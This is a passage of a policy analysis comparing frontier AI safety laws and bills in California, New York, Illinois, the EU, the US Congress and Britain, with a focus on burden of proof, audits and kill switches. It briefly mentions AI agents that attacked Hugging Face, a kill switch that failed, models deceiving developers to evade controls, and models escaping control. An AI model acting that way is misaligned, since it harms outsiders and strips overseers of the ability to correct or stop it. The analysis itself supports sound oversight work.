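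Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In his veto message, he also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

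The objection about settings is good for misuse or for automated decisions in hospitals, but weaker for loss of control, which can begin in a laboratory before a model has any customers. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still selects models by size. It applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the vetoed bill. The two bills differ mainly in what they require developers to do.

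New York's law changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included the developer's own use of a model, except for training, development, testing and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied before any public release.

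Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls her proposed amendments a complete rewrite and reports that legislative leaders strengthened them before the December signing. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

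The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no ban on unreasonable risk. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and removed a duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. "Deploy" now means making a model available to someone outside the company.

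The original ban had weaknesses too. It did not define "unreasonable", and the attorney general would have had to sue the developer to enforce it. A judge would probably have found a 10% chance of extinction unreasonable, but it is much less clear how the judge would have ruled on a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even so, the ban would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment, a power the final act does not expressly give her.

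### When developers have to produce evidence

None of the three state laws requires evidence of safety before training. A large developer in New York will need to file a disclosure statement before it develops a model, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Signatories of the Code also run lighter tests at points they choose during development and complete a full risk assessment before release.

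SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule, though in New York it will need the regulator's agreement. The EU AI Act may have a larger gap in covering internal use, because it applies to models that companies put on the European market. A model that a company used only for research in its American laboratory might never come under the Act, however dangerous it was.

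California requires developers to publish a report on a model by the time they release it, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. The report can come out with the model, so officials may have no time to examine it first. Under the EU's Code, developers send the AI Office a detailed report around the time of release but don't wait for approval. By contrast, even the American drug law of 1938 gave officials time to object before a drug went on sale.

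Developers must also report some failures. California allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and New York will allow 72 hours, though both require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the harm reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

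The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that SB 53 didn't require a report. The original text of New York's law would have fit the attack better because it covered incidents involving a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm.

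### What an audit in Illinois would show

Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

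Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework or misreport its tests. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with a limit as lax as xAI's 2025 limit on dishonesty could therefore pass its audit by staying within that limit.

### What happens when the evidence is inadequate

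Suppose a developer follows its published framework and honestly reports a 5% chance that its new model will kill everyone. If the framework doesn't require the developer to stop, SB 53 gives the attorney general no ground for blocking the release, though it would let the attorney general seek a penalty if the developer failed to publish the report.

Given that estimate, a signatory of the EU's Code could not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it had reduced the risk and assessed it again, unless its own criteria treated a 5% chance as acceptable. A company that set such lax criteria would have to defend them to the AI Office. The Code therefore requires companies to stop when the evidence isn't good enough, but they make the first judgment of whether it is.

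The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Although developers must supply evidence from the start, the Commission can order them to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has given it serious and substantiated grounds for concern. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

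Europe's fines are also much larger. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or $600 million, in Europe, but at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws don't clearly cap the total for a continuing violation, so the total could grow. But a developer that expected to earn billions from a model would be unlikely to delay its release to avoid a $1 million fine.

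California's attorney general also has to discover a violation before suing over it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and its own suspicions. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe and justify what they remove.

SB 53 gives whistleblowers unusually strong protection. If an employee who works on safety shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to their being punished, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. This is the law's clearest reversal of the burden of proof, and it may hold a California developer to a higher standard of proof for firing a safety researcher than for releasing a model.

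The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The pending case is the first major court test of a developer's responsibility. SB 53, the law Newsom signed, imposes no general duty to maintain adequate safeguards, so the allegation is closer to the reasonable-care standard in the vetoed bill than to SB 53's duties. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

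### California's independent verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that they would create a separate Californian regime before national and international standards were ready.

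SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But if companies can choose their verifier, they may prefer a lenient one.

An earlier draft would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed its developer took reasonable care. Anyone suing over harm from the model would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

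Nine days after Newsom signed SB 813, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the law's deadline for the verifiers' approval criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work on the auditor register, which AB 1405 requires by 2029. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) confirms that these are the two laws the order accelerates.

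The order also asked for advice on changes that go well beyond current law. Verifiers could work inside large developers' laboratories, and companies' safety frameworks might have to meet standards that a verifier considered adequate. The second change would matter most, because a company could no longer pass simply by following its own rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that another proposal would require a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it worked, reviving an idea from the bill Newsom had vetoed. Developers would then have to provide evidence that they could shut a model down, which is one part of controllability. A working switch would still do little good if operators noticed the danger too late or a copy of the model was running elsewhere.

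Newsom's administration published its recommendations in a report in November. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

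## Proposals and government responses since 2025

Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from an off switch for frontier models to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but none of the bills described here had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

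The table lists the main bills by how much a developer would have to prove, starting with the least.

| Bill and lead sponsors | What it covers | What the developer must show | Main penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act:** Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Systems built with over $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | It can shut the model down | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order | Introduced July 2026 |
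| **Secure AI Development Act:** Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat) | The most advanced models | The model has gone through secure testing before release | None in Warner's summary | Announced July 2026 |
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act:** Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | It has taken part in a federal evaluation | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |
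| **FRONTIER Act, July text:** Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | For the largest developers, that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced July 2026, revised by Trahan in November |
| **MONITOR Act:** Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Advanced models | Enough to win approval before release | No release without approval | New in December 2026 |
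| **SAFE AI Act:** Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Frontier models | The model meets federal standards before internal use or release | Civil penalties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:** Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Superintelligence, with a pause on other advanced AI | No evidence would lift the ban | 20 years in prison, or the "corporate death penalty" | Announced as forthcoming, September 2026 |

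### Shutdown and testing

The AI Kill Switch Act would require proof of one part of controllability. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to throttle a model, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, under a graduated system described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The company would also have to report certain incidents and keep the model's weights and activity records for investigators.

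A shutdown mechanism is easier to check than most claims about safety, because an inspector can order a shutdown and time it. But the test has to be realistic, since OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. If the rules apply only to companies that meet both the computing and the revenue conditions, a developer that had built a very dangerous model but not yet sold it would be exempt.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government examine the most advanced AI models before their public release. The bill would create a mandatory secure testing environment for these models and a voluntary safety-incident reporting system modeled on aviation's. Warner's summary does not specify a passing standard, so the testing would produce evidence without settling what happens if the results are bad.

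Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a similar gap, although it sounds stricter. It would forbid a company to release an advanced model unless the company had taken part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and handed over any information the programme requested. But the bill wouldn't require the model to pass the evaluation, so a developer could legally release a model with alarming results unless Congress had by then adopted the permanent rules that the department would have to propose.

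### The FRONTIER Act's test

The FRONTIER Act goes further by defining what result would be good enough. Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, in June. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that FRONTIER was drawn from it. Obernolte introduced the narrower bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

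Much of the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles California's SB 53. The bill would also require a yearly compliance audit, as Illinois will. It is stricter than SB 53 on incidents, since developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. It is also stricter on fines, which could reach $1 million a day for a continuing violation.

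The new element is a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This legal test uses the same expected-value reasoning as Bostrom and Jones.

The assessors would be private "independent verification organisations", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer would need one only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would assess both internal use and release. It would report to the company and the government at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that a new ability invalidated an earlier favourable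 finding.

The bill does not tie these reports to training or release, so a developer could train and release a model between two reports. The first report could also take about two years to arrive. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers could then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have six months to report.

### Applying the test to a model

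A hypothetical model has a 90% chance of producing $200 billion in benefits, for an expected benefit of $180 billion. It also has a 1% chance of helping criminals kill 10,000 people, which is an expected loss of $1 billion at $10 million a life. A one in a million chance of causing human extinction adds $80 billion to the expected loss.

The total risk is $81 billion, which is less than $180 billion, so the model passes. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 100,000, the total would be $801 billion and the model would fail. The model breaks even when the chance of extinction is about 1 in 450,000.

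That limit depends on choices the bill leaves to the verifier:

| Way of counting | Highest chance of extinction that passes |
|---|---|
| As above | About 1 in 450,000 |
| Count only the 340 million people in the United States as lost | About 1 in 19,000 |
| Add a 1% chance that the model prevents 100 million deaths | About 1 in 7,900 |
| Count 1,000 future lives lost for every person alive now | About 1 in 450 million |

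The most lenient of these limits is more than 50,000 times the strictest. The third row shows how easily a hopeful forecast can justify a large risk. A safety laboratory that is good at detecting a model's hacking skills has no special ability to predict whether the model will cure cancer, so the forecast will probably come from the developer, which wants to pass.

There is also no upper limit on the risk a verifier could accept. A verifier who accepted Bostrom's break-even rule could approve a model as dangerous as Hubinger fears, but no nuclear regulator could approve that much risk under its ordinary limits.

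The test may also exclude extinction, because the bill, like SB 53, counts only "material" risks, and one chance in a million might not qualify. In the example, that would reduce the counted risk from $81 billion to $1 billion. The bill also has the same minimum incident size as SB 53, so it would not count a thousand separate incidents with 40 deaths each, though it counts every benefit, however small. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, an exclusion that could cover military use.

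Finally, the test compares the model's benefits with its risks, but doesn't compare the model with a safer version. Suppose the developer in the example could halve the chance of extinction for $1 billion. The precaution would be worth $40 billion, and a British nuclear operator would have to take it. Under FRONTIER's definition, the developer would not have to, because it has already passed the test. Nor would it have to accept a six-month delay that made the model much safer.

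### Who could stop a model

A verifier could recommend changes but could not stop a developer from going ahead without them. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer could be fined for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill has no express penalty for failing the test itself. Verifiers would have reason to be strict mainly because they could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out not to meet the standard.

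The Commerce Secretary would have the power to suspend a model's training, internal use or release on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

At this stage the burden of proof is on the government, but the standard is low. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and a court could overturn a final order only if it were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster might be years away.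 A narrower reading would leave the Secretary unable to act on a model that failed the verifier's test but posed no immediate danger.

The same section would reduce federal power by making emergency orders the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department has already used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Under the July text, Anthropic might have been able to challenge those restrictions in court.

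Another provision could leave dangerous models outside the law, because the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass a new act to cover it.

### Federal rules and state laws

FRONTIER would also have overridden the state laws, an effect known as federal pre-emption. The White House had wanted this for AI since at least November 2025, when President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order with a similar aim followed in December.

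The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July FRONTIER text had no time limit but covered fewer subjects. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Those subjects cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require. They don't obviously cover a duty to take reasonable care or a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, so the bill might have removed the weaker state rules and still allowed stricter ones like those that Newsom vetoed and Hochul had lawmakers take out.

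Opponents objected to trading state rules for federal ones that might be weaker. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government instead of the companies.

By December the coalition had won the argument against overriding stronger state laws, at least with the legislators who wrote the main bills. On 19 November Trahan announced a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that neither this version nor the SAFE and MONITOR bills would override stronger state laws. But the revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally sponsored it, although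 Trahan says they are still talking.

### Approval before use

The MONITOR and SAFE bills would come much closer to putting the burden of proof on the developer. On 13 September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had asked whether Congress was asleep at the wheel and praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. His MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the evidence were inconclusive, the model would presumably stay unreleased.

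The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. Hashim and colleagues write that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. (Warner has an unrelated bill with the same short name, about sexual images made with AI.)

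The bill would also regulate how fast developers build. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, could limit how quickly a company's models improve or the resources it puts into them, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Developers would have to justify the pace of their work before a dangerous model existed, whereas approval at release comes only afterward. The limits would apply to every American company at once, so careful companies would not fall behind less careful domestic competitors.

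The bill's sponsors describe its aim more modestly. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said that companies ought to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Officials have yet to write the standards that would determine how much companies must show. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. If the bill became law in July 2027, a developer could work until January 2029 with little constraint from it beyond the possibility of an emergency order.

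### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The legislation that Sanders and Casar plan to introduce would not let a developer escape its restrictions by proving that its AI is safe. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* calls the ban permanent, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence set conditions for lifting its prohibition. The pause on other advanced AI is temporary and would end once a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A slow or underfunded agency could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely.

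The ban's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as AI that someone could easily modify to do this. The Statement's definition covers only AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

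Leading models already write software, translate, draft contracts and solve mathematical problems as well as most people or better, so if "human" means a typical person, a court could decide that some models now on sale are superintelligence. The agency would then have to supervise their destruction. An assistant that was only as good as an ordinary office worker at many kinds of work might qualify, even if it posed no threat to anyone. The ban would cover far less if "human" means the best expert in each field.

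A court might prefer the narrower reading, because a separate pause on advanced AI would have little purpose if the ban already covered all of it. The sponsors' press release also supports this reading, since it refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. But people facing 20 years in prison would want a clearer definition. The summary's other definition, AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the danger the sponsors describe. It would be harder to test for, because letting a model attempt this would be unsafe.

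### The White House accord

Politicians from both parties responded to the September warnings, including the Democrats Ro Khanna and Mark Kelly and the Republicans Ted Cruz and Anna Paulina Luna. Khanna, a congressman from California, called for certification that a developer can contain its model. Containment is narrower than controllability, because a model can be securely confined and still fail to follow instructions.

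President Trump said he was not worried about AI causing human extinction, but on 29 September he and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is confusing because an executive order issued that day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

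On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before knowing what minimum the auditors should check against. Still, the audits could begin a year before Illinois requires its first audits.

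A voluntary accord cannot compel a company to stop, but the administration has other means of pressure, as the restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise how the administration already handles new models. A law would at least require officials to give reasons that a court could examine, and it would also bind the next president.

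### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to discuss the danger from AI but have not agreed on a limit. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement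 released after the talks included this agreement.

A promise of human control means little until "control" is defined and the other side can check that the promise is being kept. Neither government has publicly accepted a risk threshold, a capability threshold or inspections, so an American developer still has no assurance that a Chinese rival would stop if the American developer did. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, because both countries would have better evidence about a shared danger if each learned when the other's systems had escaped control.

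### The campaign in the British Parliament

In Britain the demand for binding rules has come mostly from outside the government. ControlAI, the group behind the British poll on proof of safety, asked members of both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures to support a statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. More than 100 had signed by December 2025, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Much like Tegmark, they distinguished superintelligence from specialised AI for science and medicine, which they welcomed.

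The signatories were asking the government to keep Labour's 2024 election manifesto promise of binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government replied that existing rules already regulated AI and that its position on preparing the law for new challenges had not changed. Those rules covered uses of AI, such as in medical devices or decisions about someone's personal data. Under them, no regulator had the job of deciding, before a company trained a model, whether the company could control it.
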